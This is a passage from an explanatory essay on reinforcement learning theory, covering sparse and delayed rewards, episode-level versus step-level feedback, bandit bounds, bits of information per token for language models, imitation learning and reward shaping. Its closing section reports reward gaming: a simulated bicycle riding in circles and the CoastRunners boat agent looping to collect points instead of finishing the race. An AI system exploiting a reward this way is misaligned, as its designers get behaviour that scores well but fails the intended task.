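Here $u_t$ is the agent's velocity during move $t$, $\Delta t$ is the length of a move, and $x_T$ and $f$ are the final positions of the agent and the target. The first term is a bonus of overall size $g$ for finishing near the target, and the second penalizes effort with weight $c$. The bonus is substantial only within a distance of about $1/\sqrt{\kappa}$ of the target, so raising $\kappa$ makes the reward sparser in space. Raising $M$ makes it sparser in time, because more moves share one bonus.

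The agent learns by REINFORCE and adds random noise to its moves. The noise makes the target effectively larger, because a badly aimed attempt sometimes hits it by luck. Let $d$ be the distance between the agent's average end point and the target at the start of training, measured in units of this effective target size. In the simplest version, where the target always ends up in the same place, the learning time for a distant target is roughly proportional to

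$$\frac{e^{d^2/2}}{d^2}$$

By this formula, placing the target 6 units away instead of 4 multiplies the learning time by nearly 10,000. The average update is proportional to the chance of a hit, which shrinks as $e^{-d^2/2}$. Learning time also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions but does not depend on the number of moves.

More moves add a second phase of learning. The agent first learns to reach the target by a crooked route, because the bonus depends only on where it finishes. The effort penalty then gradually evens out its moves until the route is straight. The end point settles at a rate of $c/T + g'$, where $T$ is the duration of an episode and $g'$ is the strength of the target's pull, while differences between moves shrink at a rate of $c/T$. If $g'$ is nine times $c/T$, the end point settles ten times as fast as the route straightens. A small effort penalty makes the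 second phase long, but a crooked route then reduces the agent's reward only slightly.

An agent can avoid the exponential slowdown by exploring widely while it is far from the target and narrowing its search as it improves. Its learning time then grows with the cube of the starting distance, so going from 4 units to 6 multiplies the time by a little over three. However, the best noise in Vastola and Rajan's solution lies along the line between the agent's current end point and the target, and an agent that has never hit the target doesn't know where that line is. The slowdown also becomes polynomial, without this knowledge, when the target's position varies widely with the information the agent observes. In that case, training first pushes the agent's response to that information further from the correct one, which scatters its end points around the target and produces more hits.

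Vastola and Rajan do not claim that their model describes all tasks, and several of its simplifications favour the conclusion that delay is mild. The agent's moves do not affect the target or anything the agent observes later. Its policy is linear, with separate adjustable numbers for each move. Most importantly, the equations follow the average update, as if the learner took tiny steps over a vast number of episodes. Much of the harm from late rewards comes from noise in individual updates, which averaging removes. The equations also use a learning rate that rises in proportion to $M$. With a fixed rate, learning time would grow in proportion to the number of moves, and in real training the noise limits how far a designer can raise the rate.

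Longer episodes can also create spatial sparsity. In the pursuit model, only the sum of the moves matters, so a later move can correct an earlier one. In the 20-choice task, no later choice can repair a mistake, and each additional choice halves the chance of success. With 40 choices, a random learner would succeed about once in a trillion episodes. In the simulations in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025), the delay between completing a subtask and collecting its reward also strongly affected the quality of the learned policy. In some cases, more frequent rewards lowered the success rate, so reward frequency alone is a poor guide to a task's difficulty.

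### The cost of one number per episode

A learner may earn rewards during an episode but see only their total at the end. It can work out the reward for each step by comparing episodes. If a route through rooms A and B earns 5, one through A and C earns 7, and one through B and C earns 6, then A is worth 3, B is worth 2 and C is worth 4. When the totals are noisy, the learner needs more episodes and looks for the step rewards whose sums best fit the data. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020) formalized this problem and adapted methods from bandit theory to it.

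Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, analysed learning from a fixed set of recorded episodes, each labelled with its total reward. Their procedure fits step rewards to half of the episodes, fills in the missing rewards in the other half, and passes these to any algorithm that expects a reward at every step. Apart from a term for the desired level of confidence, the fitted rewards misjudge a policy's value by at most an amount of order

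$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log|\mathcal{R}|}{n}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $n$ is the number of recorded episodes and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration. The total reward lies between 0 and 1. To keep the error constant, $n$ has to grow with $H^3$, so episodes twice as long call for eight times as many of them.

$C$ measures how well the data cover the policy. It is the largest ratio of how often the policy takes an action in a situation to how often the recorded behaviour did. If the data come from a learner choosing at random, each of the 20 correct choices appears in half the episodes, so $C$ is 2 for the policy that gets them all right, even though the full sequence appears only about once in a million episodes. Jia and colleagues proved that data covering the individual steps are enough for learning from totals. Researchers had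 commonly assumed that the data had to cover whole sequences.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) gives a more exact estimate of how many extra episodes a learner needs when it receives only one label per episode. Each of the $H$ steps earns between 0 and 1, and the learner must come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible total. With good coverage and only a label for the whole episode, this takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. With a reward for every step, the known minimum is of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. The difference is a factor of $H$, or about 20 times as many episodes for a 20-step task if the constants are similar. The worst case is a chain with one situation per step and two actions, so neither exploration nor unpredictable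 surroundings can explain the number of episodes it requires. Ren and Xie also showed that when the learner receives comparisons between pairs of episodes instead, the number needed depends on $H$ in the same way, multiplied by constants that depend on how the judge makes comparisons.

These results require the label to equal the sum of the step rewards, at least on average. Ren and Xie proved that learning can become exponentially harder when the label is the product of the step rewards, as in the 20-choice task, where one wrong choice makes the result 0. A learner with recorded data may need on the order of $2^H$ episodes, even when $C$ is at most 2. For 20 steps, their formula gives a minimum of 262,144 episodes to bring the expected shortfall in the success rate below one in eight. A product is harder to learn from because a correct choice affects it only when the other 19 are correct,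 whereas a correct choice always raises a sum.

A designer could turn the product into a sum by treating the whole history as part of the situation. A correct last choice would earn 1 if it followed 19 correct ones, and all other choices would earn 0. But the random data contain that situation and choice only about once in a million episodes, so $C$ would rise from 2 to about a million. The benign results require both a reward that adds up over situations and data that cover those situations well, and this task can meet only one of these conditions at a time.

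Learners that collect their own data face the further problem of deciding what to try. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, designed an algorithm that looks for the most optimistic combination of step rewards and values that still fits the totals observed so far. It follows the resulting policy for part of an episode and then switches to a fixed reference policy, varying the switching point to gather information about every step. For totals between 0 and 1, the number of episodes it needs is of order

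$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

leaving out logarithms and a term for the complexity of the functions it fits. The number $C_{\text{cov}}$ describes how well the best possible data set could cover all the policies the learner might try. A comparable algorithm with a reward for every step needs fewer episodes by a factor of about $H$. Chen and colleagues also showed why their algorithm has to fit rewards and values together. A learner that settles on step rewards first may get them wrong and then stay in a part of the task where no new data can correct the mistake, however long it continues.

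Even a short task can be hard if coverage is poor. Chen and colleagues constructed a two-step task with fully known transitions, where rewards depend on $d$ unknown numbers through a simple formula. A learner needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes if it sees a separate reward for each step, but a number exponential in $d$ if it sees only the total. The structure of the step rewards lets a learner predict the rewards of actions it has never tried. Adding the rewards together destroys this structure, and learning becomes as hard as a known bandit problem in which a learner can try actions for a very long time without learning anything useful. This result is consistent with the algorithm's guarantee, which becomes weak when the learner has very many distinct actions to cover. With few situations and actions, learning from totals remains feasible even if rewards change arbitrarily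 between episodes. The regret bounds listed in *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (2025) for such tasks are all polynomial in episode length.

The learner also needs a record of what it did. In *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback*, Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan (2026) studied a learner that sees the total reward but not the situations it visited or the actions it took. They proved that such a learner's regret must grow exponentially with episode length in the worst case. Particular tasks can be much easier. On a problem where the learner accepts or refuses a series of offers, their algorithm did about as well as a leading method that saw every step.

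### Labels at every k-th step

A designer who can't label every step may still be able to label every fifth or tenth. In the 20-choice task, suppose each label indicates whether all the choices since the previous label were correct. The learner can then search each segment separately, and all of them in the same episodes. The third column of the table gives the most episodes it could need to find the correct choices for every segment.

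| Labels per episode | Steps per label | Episodes needed at most, 20-choice task | Exponential factor for yes/no ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 22,026 |
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 148 |
| 4 | 5 | 32 | 12 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 1.6 |

A single extra label at the midpoint removes most of the difficulty. The last column comes from a more general result about ratings. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, divided each episode into $m$ equal segments and compared two kinds of label. One is a thumbs up or down, where the probability of a thumbs up rises with the segment's total reward $x$ along the S-shaped curve $1/(1+e^{-x})$. The regret then contains the factor

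$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for a step, which the table takes to be 1. Du and colleagues proved that an exponential factor of nearly this size is unavoidable.

A judge who likes everything gives the learner little information. If the chance of a thumbs up follows a logistic curve, a drive by an autonomous car worth 10 has a 99.995 per cent chance of getting one, and a drive with a mistake, worth 9, has a 99.988 per cent chance. A learner would need an enormous number of ratings to detect the difference. If the judge instead rates four clips worth 2.5 each, a mistake that lowers one clip to 1.5 reduces its chance from 92 to 82 per cent. Comparing the two complete drives directly would also help. The judge would prefer the better one 73 per cent of the time, because the choice depends only on the difference in their values.

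Du and colleagues' other kind of label is the sum of the rewards in each segment, with some noise. With these labels, the best achievable regret doesn't depend on $m$, apart from logarithmic factors, so extra labels hardly help. This is compatible with the extra factor of $H$ in Ren and Xie's result because the two analyses treat noise differently. Du and colleagues add independent noise at each step, so the typical error in a total grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{H}$. Ren and Xie allow any label between 0 and $H$ that is correct on average, so the error can grow in proportion to $H$. More frequent labels are therefore most useful when a judge's overall grade is much noisier than the sum of that judge's grades for the parts.

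Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extended both findings to tasks with too many situations to estimate separately, provided that known features describe the situations well enough. They also let the learner decide where to divide each episode, for example according to what happened in it. In their analysis, this flexibility did not substantially help with yes/no ratings, and segments of equal length gave the best guarantee.

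Labels at intervals can also help when the effects of an early action fade before the end. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) models factory lines and chains of reasoning as sequences of stages, each of which blurs the difference between good and bad earlier work. In this model, if each stage has a 10 per cent chance of turning a good item faulty or a faulty one good, it preserves at most 64 per cent of the evidence about earlier faults, measured by a statistical distance between outcomes. Detecting a fault from final inspections then takes at least about 87 times as many items if ten stages lie in between, and at least about five billion times as many if fifty do. A checkpoint every five stages lowers this minimum to about nine times as many, even for the stage furthest from its next checkpoint.

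If all stages weaken the evidence equally, evenly spaced checkpoints are best because they minimize the longest gap. Otherwise, checkpoints should be closer together where the evidence weakens fastest. Emadi proves that the number of checkpoints must grow almost in proportion to the number of stages to keep the amount of data manageable. Repeating the rest of the process many times from the same starting point is a poor substitute for checkpoints, because the repetitions tend to share the same errors. If their results have a correlation of 0.2, 500 repetitions provide only about as much information as 5 independent ones.

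Emadi attributes the contrast with Jia and colleagues' result to coverage, which in this setting gets exponentially worse as the process gets longer. The bound also applies to tests that use final outcomes alone. A learner that records each item's condition after every stage could estimate how conditions change between stages and combine these estimates with the final results. Early faults are hard to detect because their effects fade, which also makes them less important. In the factory example, a fault ten stages before the end lowers the chance of a good product by 11 percentage points, but one fifty stages before the end lowers it by only about 0.001 points. A designer who cares only about the final product loses almost nothing by missing the earlier fault. The case for checkpoints is stronger when early faults matter in themselves, or when a single one ruins the result.

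When a task succeeds only if every step is correct, adding up the step labels can reward the wrong behaviour. A learner that gets each of 100 steps right 99 per cent of the time has an average score of 99 and completes the whole task in 37 per cent of attempts. A learner that always fails the same step and gets the rest right also scores 99 but never completes the task. Training on the product of the labels would distinguish the two, but it makes feedback scarce again. At 95 per cent accuracy per step, the learning signal over 100 steps is only about 0.6 per cent as strong as with the sum. Emadi proposes starting with the sum and shifting gradually to the product as the learner improves.

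## Theory of scores compared with correct answers

Suppose a learner has to find the one right option among 1,000. If a teacher names it, the learner needs one try. If the learner hears only "right" or "wrong" and never repeats an option, it needs about 500 tries on average. The scores arrive immediately after every try, so the difference comes only from the type of feedback, not from its delay or frequency. The difference disappears when there are only two options, as in the corridor.

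Most tasks call for different answers in different situations, and what the learner finds out in one situation can help in others. In *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification*, Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024) analysed a learner that sorts a stream of items into $k$ categories. It knows a set of candidate rules, one of which classifies every item correctly. After each guess it finds out either the item's true category or only whether the guess was right. They proved that, compared with seeing the true category, right-or-wrong feedback multiplies the lowest achievable number of mistakes by at most a constant times $k$, and that some sets of rules reach this limit. The learner must randomize its guesses to guarantee this limit, because without randomness the factor can be as large as $k \log k$.

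The cost can also be far smaller. Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, studied a similar task with $K$ categories, $N$ candidate rules and $T$ guesses, where even the best rule may make mistakes. Regret here is the learner's mistakes minus those of the best rule. With right-or-wrong feedback, the lowest regret that any algorithm can guarantee is of order

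$$\min\big(N+\sqrt{T},\ \sqrt{KT\ln N}\big)$$

up to logarithmic factors. A learner that sees the true categories has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. With 1,000 categories, 500 rules and a million guesses, these formulas give 1,500 and 1,000. Working out which of the few rules are good has a roughly fixed cost, which doesn't grow with the number of guesses. If there are many more rules than $\sqrt{KT}$, about 32,000 here, right-or-wrong feedback again multiplies the regret by about $\sqrt{K}$. The result requires each item to have one correct category, or at most a small fixed number of them.

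### Seeing one reward or all of them

Bandit theory offers a more general comparison. In each of $T$ rounds, a learner picks one of $K$ options, whose rewards may change over time in any way. It then sees either the reward of its own choice (bandit feedback) or the rewards of all $K$ options (full information). Eldowa, Cesari and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimax Regret for Online Learning with Feedback Graphs*, give the lowest regret that an algorithm can guarantee in each case:

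$$\sqrt{KT} \ \text{ for bandit feedback}, \qquad \sqrt{T\ln K} \ \text{ for full information}$$

Both bounds leave out constant factors. For 1,000 options, the ratio between them is about 12. To reach the same average regret per round, a learner with bandit feedback needs $K/\ln K$, or about 145, times as many rounds as a learner with full information. For 10 options, the ratio is about 2 and the learner with bandit feedback needs about four times as many rounds.

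The factor $\sqrt{K}$ arises because the learner must estimate the rewards of options it did not pick. When it picks an option that had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being picked, it records 1,000 times the reward, and it records 0 for every other option. These records are correct on average but noisy. If that option always gives a reward of 1, its record has a standard deviation of about 32, the square root of 1,000. The learner then passes the records to a method designed for full information.

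A learner with full information also has no need to explore. When the options' average rewards are stable, it can pick whichever has the best record so far, and its total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it continues, according to *Bandits with Side Observations* (2018). With bandit feedback, a learner following the same rule can settle on the wrong option, as it usually did in Sutton and Barto's ten-lever simulations, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Algorithms that explore well reduce this growth to the logarithm of the number of rounds, but cannot stop it.

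Rich feedback can make up for being rare. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, report results for a learner that may look at the rewards in only $m$ of its $T$ rounds. If it then sees all the rewards, its regret is of order

$$T\sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{m}}$$

Setting this equal to $\sqrt{KT}$ gives $m = T\ln K/K$. With 1,000 options, seeing every reward in one round out of 145 is therefore about as useful as seeing one's own reward in every round. A designer with a fixed budget for feedback could use this kind of calculation to choose between a few full assessments and many simple scores.

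Many real tasks fall between bandit feedback and full information. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give the example of a website visitor who clicks on an advertisement and would probably have clicked on similar ones. Eldowa and colleagues describe such cases by a number $\alpha$, the size of the largest set of options in which no option's reward reveals another's. Their algorithm has regret of order

$$\sqrt{\alpha T\,(1+\ln(K/\alpha))}$$

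If 1,000 advertisements fall into 50 groups of 20, and showing one advertisement reveals the rewards of its whole group, $\alpha$ is 50. The formula then gives less than half the regret of bandit feedback, but about five times that of full information.

Full information is the closest formal counterpart of instruction. The two are equivalent when one option earns 1 and all the others earn 0, because naming the right option then reveals every reward. In other tasks, full information reveals more, because it includes how good each option was. It can also reveal less than an adviser who knows which option will do best over the whole period. Someone who sees yesterday's returns on 1,000 shares still doesn't know which share to hold for the next ten years, whereas such an adviser could name it and leave nothing to learn. The ratio of 12 therefore measures the value of seeing the rewards of options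 not taken. The adviser's knowledge can be worth much more.

### Counting bits

Information theory measures feedback in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Naming the correct choice among $K$ equally likely options gives $\log_2 K$ bits, or about 10 for 1,000 options. A pass-or-fail reward gives fewer. If the learner passes with probability $p$, each result carries on average

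$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit at a pass rate of 50 per cent, the most possible, and about 0.08 bits at 1 per cent. Failure is then so likely that it reveals almost nothing, and success is informative but rare.

The learner searching 1,000 options gets 0.01 bits from its first try. When it finds the right option, it has received the same 10 bits the teacher would have given it, an average of 0.02 bits per try. If it could ask whether the right option was in a chosen half of the remaining ones, it would need about ten questions, because each answer would give it a full bit. Pass-or-fail rewards are therefore most informative on tasks that the learner passes about half the time.

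For language models, a final reward can give far less information per token (a word or part of a word) than correct answers do. The models first learn to predict text one token at a time, and the text shows the right answer for every prediction. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay from the AI governance research group Oxford AIGI, estimates that a token gives at most 16 bits early in this training and about 3 for most of it. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a pass-or-fail reward gets at most 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a million tokens, the limit is a hundred times lower.

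Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes an experiment consistent with this count. Researchers at the company trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each and a reward for correct answers. At one bit per attempt, the rewards carried at most about 320,000 bits. Training only a small add-on with 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that information, worked as well as training the whole model, which has billions.

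The bit count is only an upper limit on what a model can learn. Replacing pass or fail with a 32-bit number raises the limit from 1 bit to 32, but Oxford AIGI doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from such a score. The count also treats all bits as equally valuable. A hasty comment on a discussion board contains many bits about its exact wording, almost none of which are useful for anything else, whereas knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task. Even good demonstrations carry irrelevant detail, and a single bit about the learner's own mistake may be worth more than many bits of that detail. For example, a model trained on another model's answers may pick up their style and confidence without their accuracy, according to Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*.

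In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how much information a model needs to absorb from each type of feedback. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on school mathematics problems while adjusting only 13 numbers (26 bytes). Before training, it solved 76 per cent of the test problems. Training with rewards for correct answers raised this to 91 per cent, and training on worked solutions to 83 per cent. With 120 adjustable numbers, the scores were 95 and 84 per cent respectively. Worked solutions were most effective with at least a million adjustable numbers.

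Morris and colleagues hypothesize that a model has no way to separate the relevant features of a worked solution from the irrelevant ones, so it has to store both. In their account, when a model learns from rewards, features that help occur more often in successful attempts, and the effects of other features cancel out over many attempts. The comparison is complicated because the worked solutions did not come from the model, so it also had to learn an unfamiliar way of writing. Morris and colleagues also mention evidence that the original training data for this family of models included similar problems. The rewards may therefore have brought out an ability that was already there, which would take few bits.

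*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, similarly argues that rewards supply few bits of information, but all of them concern the task, so they can quickly improve a model that already succeeds some of the time. A model could not learn a language from scratch this way, because that would take far too many bits.

### One formula for both

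Policy gradients turn out to be a form of supervised learning. In supervised learning, the average update for a situation $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{teacher}}\big[\nabla\ln\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

It makes the teacher's actions more likely. The average update of a policy gradient method such as REINFORCE, for a choice with an immediate reward, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[R(a)\,\nabla\ln\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

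where $R(a)$ is the reward. The policy gradient treats the learner's own actions as if they were a teacher's, and gives each one a weight equal to its reward.

If one action $a^*$ is right and earns 1, while all others earn 0, the second average reduces to

$$\pi(a^*\mid s)\,\nabla\ln\pi(a^*\mid s)$$

This is the supervised update for $a^*$, multiplied by the learner's current chance of choosing it. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the average update is a thousandth as large. The learner makes the full supervised update about once in 1,000 attempts and no update the rest of the time. As the chance approaches 1, the two methods become the same.

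Subtracting a baseline gives failed attempts a negative weight, which has no counterpart in ordinary supervised learning. The update then makes the chosen action less likely but doesn't indicate which other action should become more likely. When a longer task has a single reward at the end, a correct step in a failed solution can become less likely along with the mistake that caused the failure.

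The formula also bears on why supervised training on a model's own successful answers reportedly works less well than a policy gradient, although it gives feedback on every token. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, no baseline and fresh attempts, the two methods make the same average update, apart from a scaling factor for each problem. Any advantage of the policy gradient must then come from other differences, such as negative weights on failures or the use of fresher attempts. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* instead attributes the advantage to all the irrelevant detail that a model has to predict in supervised training. But the model's own tokens add no information about the task beyond the reward, so counting bits for each of them greatly overstates how much information such training provides.

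### Copying a teacher in unfamiliar situations

In a task with many steps, the two methods also train on different situations. A policy gradient uses situations that the learner reached by itself, while a learner that copies demonstrations sees only those that the teacher reached. Thinking Machines compares copying demonstrations to studying a grandmaster's games, where the moves are excellent but a novice seldom gets into the same positions. After one mistake, the novice may be in a position that the grandmaster never faced, where further mistakes are more likely.

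Suppose the learner has a probability $\varepsilon$ of making an error at each step as long as it stays in situations the teacher visited. After its first error, it gets every remaining step wrong. An error at the first of $H$ steps then costs all $H$ steps, an error at the second costs $H-1$, and so on, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

$$\varepsilon H+\varepsilon(H-1)+\dots+\varepsilon=\varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}$$

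The loss can therefore grow with the square of the episode's length. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the learner gets about 2 steps wrong in an episode of 20 and about 7 in an episode of 40. If it could always recover at once, the figures would be 0.2 and 0.4.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced the DAgger (dataset aggregation) algorithm in 2011 to deal with this problem. The learner starts by copying demonstrations and then acts by itself. The teacher still gives instructive feedback, but now names the right action for each situation the learner reached, including those that followed its mistakes. The algorithm adds these answers to the earlier examples, trains the learner on all of them and repeats the process.

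If $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in those situations, and a single error adds at most $u$ to the loss when the teacher acts from then on, the expected loss is at most $u\,\varepsilon H$. For a driver who drifts slightly and can steer back, $u$ is small and the loss grows only in proportion to the episode's length. In the earlier task of 20 choices that must all be correct, no advice can repair a wrong choice, so asking the teacher what to do afterwards doesn't help.

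More recent theory has shown that the quadratic growth can be avoided even without DAgger. Suppose the learner has 1,000 candidate policies, one of which is exactly the teacher's, and neither the teacher nor the candidates choose at random. The learner watches 200 complete episodes and picks a candidate that agrees with the teacher at every step. A candidate that departs from the teacher in more than 5 per cent of episodes has a chance of at most $0.95^{200}$, or about 1 in 28,000, of agreeing throughout all 200. The chance that any such candidate does so is therefore less than 4 per cent, regardless of episode length. If the total reward for an episode lies between 0 and 1, the expected loss is probably at most 0.05, whether the episode has 20 steps or 2,000. If every step can earn up to 1, the loss grows in proportion to length, as it does with DAgger.

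In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Foster, Block and Misra proved a more general result of this kind. The older analysis held the error rate per step fixed as episodes became longer, but longer demonstrations contain more examples, so the error rate can fall. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, asking the teacher during training cannot improve the worst case. The benefit of longer demonstrations depends on using the same policy at every step. If each step needs a separate rule, the number of candidate policies multiplies with every step and the learner needs more demonstrations. Drift remains a danger when no candidate policy matches the teacher, for instance because the teacher can see something the learner cannot.

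Teachers may also choose at random, and then the way the learner copies them matters. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, proved that moving towards a better teacher can make a learner worse. Their example has three actions, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The learner chooses them 5, 35 and 60 per cent of the time, for an average reward of 0.225, and the teacher chooses them 30, 1 and 69 per cent of the time, for an average of 0.305. One common method penalizes the learner for actions that it chooses more often than the teacher does, measured by the ratio of their probabilities. The middle action has by far the largest ratio, so a small step mainly reduces the probability of that action. Most of the freed probability goes to the action with no reward, and the average reward falls to about 0.20.

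Agrawal and colleagues instead train the learner on actions that the teacher would choose in the learner's situations, as in DAgger. In the same example, a small step moves all three probabilities the same fraction of the way towards the teacher's. A step of one tenth raises the average reward to 0.233. Agrawal and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, small enough steps of this kind improve the learner as long as the teacher is better than the learner.

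### Needing someone who knows the answer

Instruction requires a teacher who knows the right action, and DAgger requires one who knows it even in the unusual situations a beginner gets into. Scoring often takes less knowledge, as in master-level chess. Erez and colleagues give another example, sorting images into more than 10,000 categories. A person who couldn't pick the right category may still be able to judge whether a proposed one fits.

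Copying can also limit a learner to its teacher's level, as it did for the network that imitated human Go players. Oxford AIGI expects models that learn mainly from human text to improve more slowly near the top of the human range, where there are few better techniques to copy. In Agrawal and colleagues' method, a small step changes the learner's average reward in proportion to how much better the teacher performs. Once the learner outperforms the teacher, further copying lowers that reward.

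## Simulated agents and the practice of adding intermediate rewards

Reward shaping means adding rewards for progress towards a goal, such as moving a robot's hand closer to a cup, to speed up learning. Designers can often recognise such progress even when they can't specify the right action. Researchers test the effects of shaping in simulation by training the same program with and without the added rewards, then comparing the speed of learning and the final behaviour. The results apply directly only to the tasks and algorithms tested, and designers often adjust a reward until it suits one particular algorithm.

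### How much intermediate rewards help

Physicists often have to turn a crystal until one of its axes of symmetry lines up with an X-ray beam. They judge its orientation from the pattern of spots that the X-rays make on a detector. Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to do this from the images alone. At each step it turns the crystal by up to ten degrees around each of two axes, and it succeeds if it comes within five degrees of a target orientation in 50 steps. The reward for step $t$ was

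$$R_t = \frac{100\,(d_{t-1}-d_t)}{d_0\sqrt{t}}$$

where $d_t$ is the angle between the crystal and the nearest target after step $t$, and $d_0$ is the angle at the start. A step towards the target earns a positive reward and a step away earns a negative one. Reaching the target earned a further 100.

Oppliger and colleagues also trained the program with a reward of −1 for every step, whichever way it turned the crystal, and 100 for reaching the target. In simulations of a cubic crystal, with five training runs, the program learned more slowly with this sparser reward but performed equally well by the end.

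The sparser reward probably worked because success was not very rare. A cubic crystal has several equivalent axes, and steps of ten degrees cover the range quickly, so an untrained program should sometimes reach a target. An untrained program would almost never succeed in the problem of 20 choices that must all be correct. The reward for progress also required the crystal's true orientation, which was available in the simulator but would not be in a laboratory. After training, the program needed no rewards, and it took one or two more steps, on average, to align real crystals than simulated ones.

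The timing of an intermediate reward matters too. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* describes a game in which several agents must cross a grid with coloured laser beams. An agent can safely stand in a beam of its own colour and block it for the others, but dies in a beam of any other colour. The agents earn 1 for collecting a gem or reaching an exit, lose 1 for dying in a beam, and earn nothing for getting past a laser. A standard algorithm could not complete the game, and two algorithms designed to discover useful subgoals did no better. Those two completed the game once it no longer contained unrewarded subgoals.

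On a smaller map, the researchers gave each agent an added reward the first time it crossed each laser, either immediately or one to four steps later. The number of available rewards stayed the same, so this was a fair test of delay. Over 30 runs with each delay, the agents learned better policies the sooner the reward came. With no delay, they learned a good policy much faster than agents without the added reward.

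The study found on another map that more frequent rewards can go with less success. Three of that map's 101 possible transitions between situations reached the goal and earned a reward. Disabling four unrewarded transitions raised the rewarded share from 2.97 to 3.09 per cent, yet an agent moving at random then reached the goal less often. This does not show that extra rewards do harm, because the researchers removed possible moves and added no rewards. The laser experiment is better evidence that sparsity alone does not measure difficulty, since the delay changed the result while the share of rewarded transitions stayed constant.

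### Rewards that a learner can collect forever

An intermediate reward can also change which behaviour is best. Suppose the designer of the five-cell corridor keeps the reward of 1 at the exit and adds 0.1 for every step to the right, with nothing for a step to the left. A learner that steps right, left, right, left forever collects 0.1 on every second move. This is a positive reward cycle, a loop of actions that returns to its starting point with a net gain in reward. Its return is

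$$0.1\,(1+\gamma^2+\gamma^4+\dots)=\frac{0.1}{1-\gamma^2}$$

while the return for walking straight out is

$$0.1\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\gamma^4)+\gamma^4$$

At a discount factor of 0.99, the loop is worth about 5.0 and finishing about 1.45, so the learner does better by not finishing. It can do slightly better than the loop by walking to cell 5 first, collecting 0.1 on each move, and then going back and forth beside the exit, which is worth about 5.2. At a discount factor of 0.9, the loop is worth only 0.53 and finishing 1.07, so the learner finishes. The best policy switches from leaving to staying at a discount factor of about 0.956. A designer who tested the reward at 0.9 and later raised the discount factor above that point would see a working system stop finishing its task.

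Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into this problem with a simulated bicycle. The learner first had to balance and then ride to a distant goal. For balancing, the reward was 0 at every step and −1 for a fall, according to Randløv's *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*. In early experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the learner for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near its starting point, earning rewards while heading towards the goal and losing nothing on the way back. Circles of the right size are also physically stable for a bicycle, so the policy was easy to learn.

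Lagoudakis and Parr, in *Model-Free Least Squares Policy Iteration*, used a reward proportional to the net change in the distance to the goal, so riding away from the goal lost as much reward as riding the same distance towards it gained. Their simulated bicycle started at right angles to a goal one kilometre away, and the successful policies usually reached it after riding about one kilometre. They needed a second intermediate reward for keeping the bicycle upright and admitted to "some slight unease" about how much shaping and adjustment the task had needed. To check that the rewards had not made the problem trivial, they set the discount factor to 0, so that the learner considered only the next reward. The bicycle then crashed immediately in every trial, which showed that the learner still had to work out the longer-term effects of its actions.

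Designers still combine many rewards for this kind of task. *CycleRL* (2026) describes a bicycle controller whose reward is a weighted sum of five parts, including one for keeping to a target speed and a constant reward for every step the bicycle stays in operation. The constant reward suits balancing because the goal is to keep going. In the corridor, a reward of 0.1 for every step inside would make staying forever worth 10 at a discount factor of 0.99, so the learner would avoid the exit.

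A designer can create a positive cycle without adding any reward by hand. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, with the game's own score as its reward. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game gives no direct reward for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that getting a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

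DeepMind (2020) attributes the failure to poorly designed reward shaping, because the targets were supposed to lead the boat towards the finish. The learning algorithm worked well. It found a policy that earned more of the specified reward than the intended policy did, so longer training would not have sent the boat to the finish.

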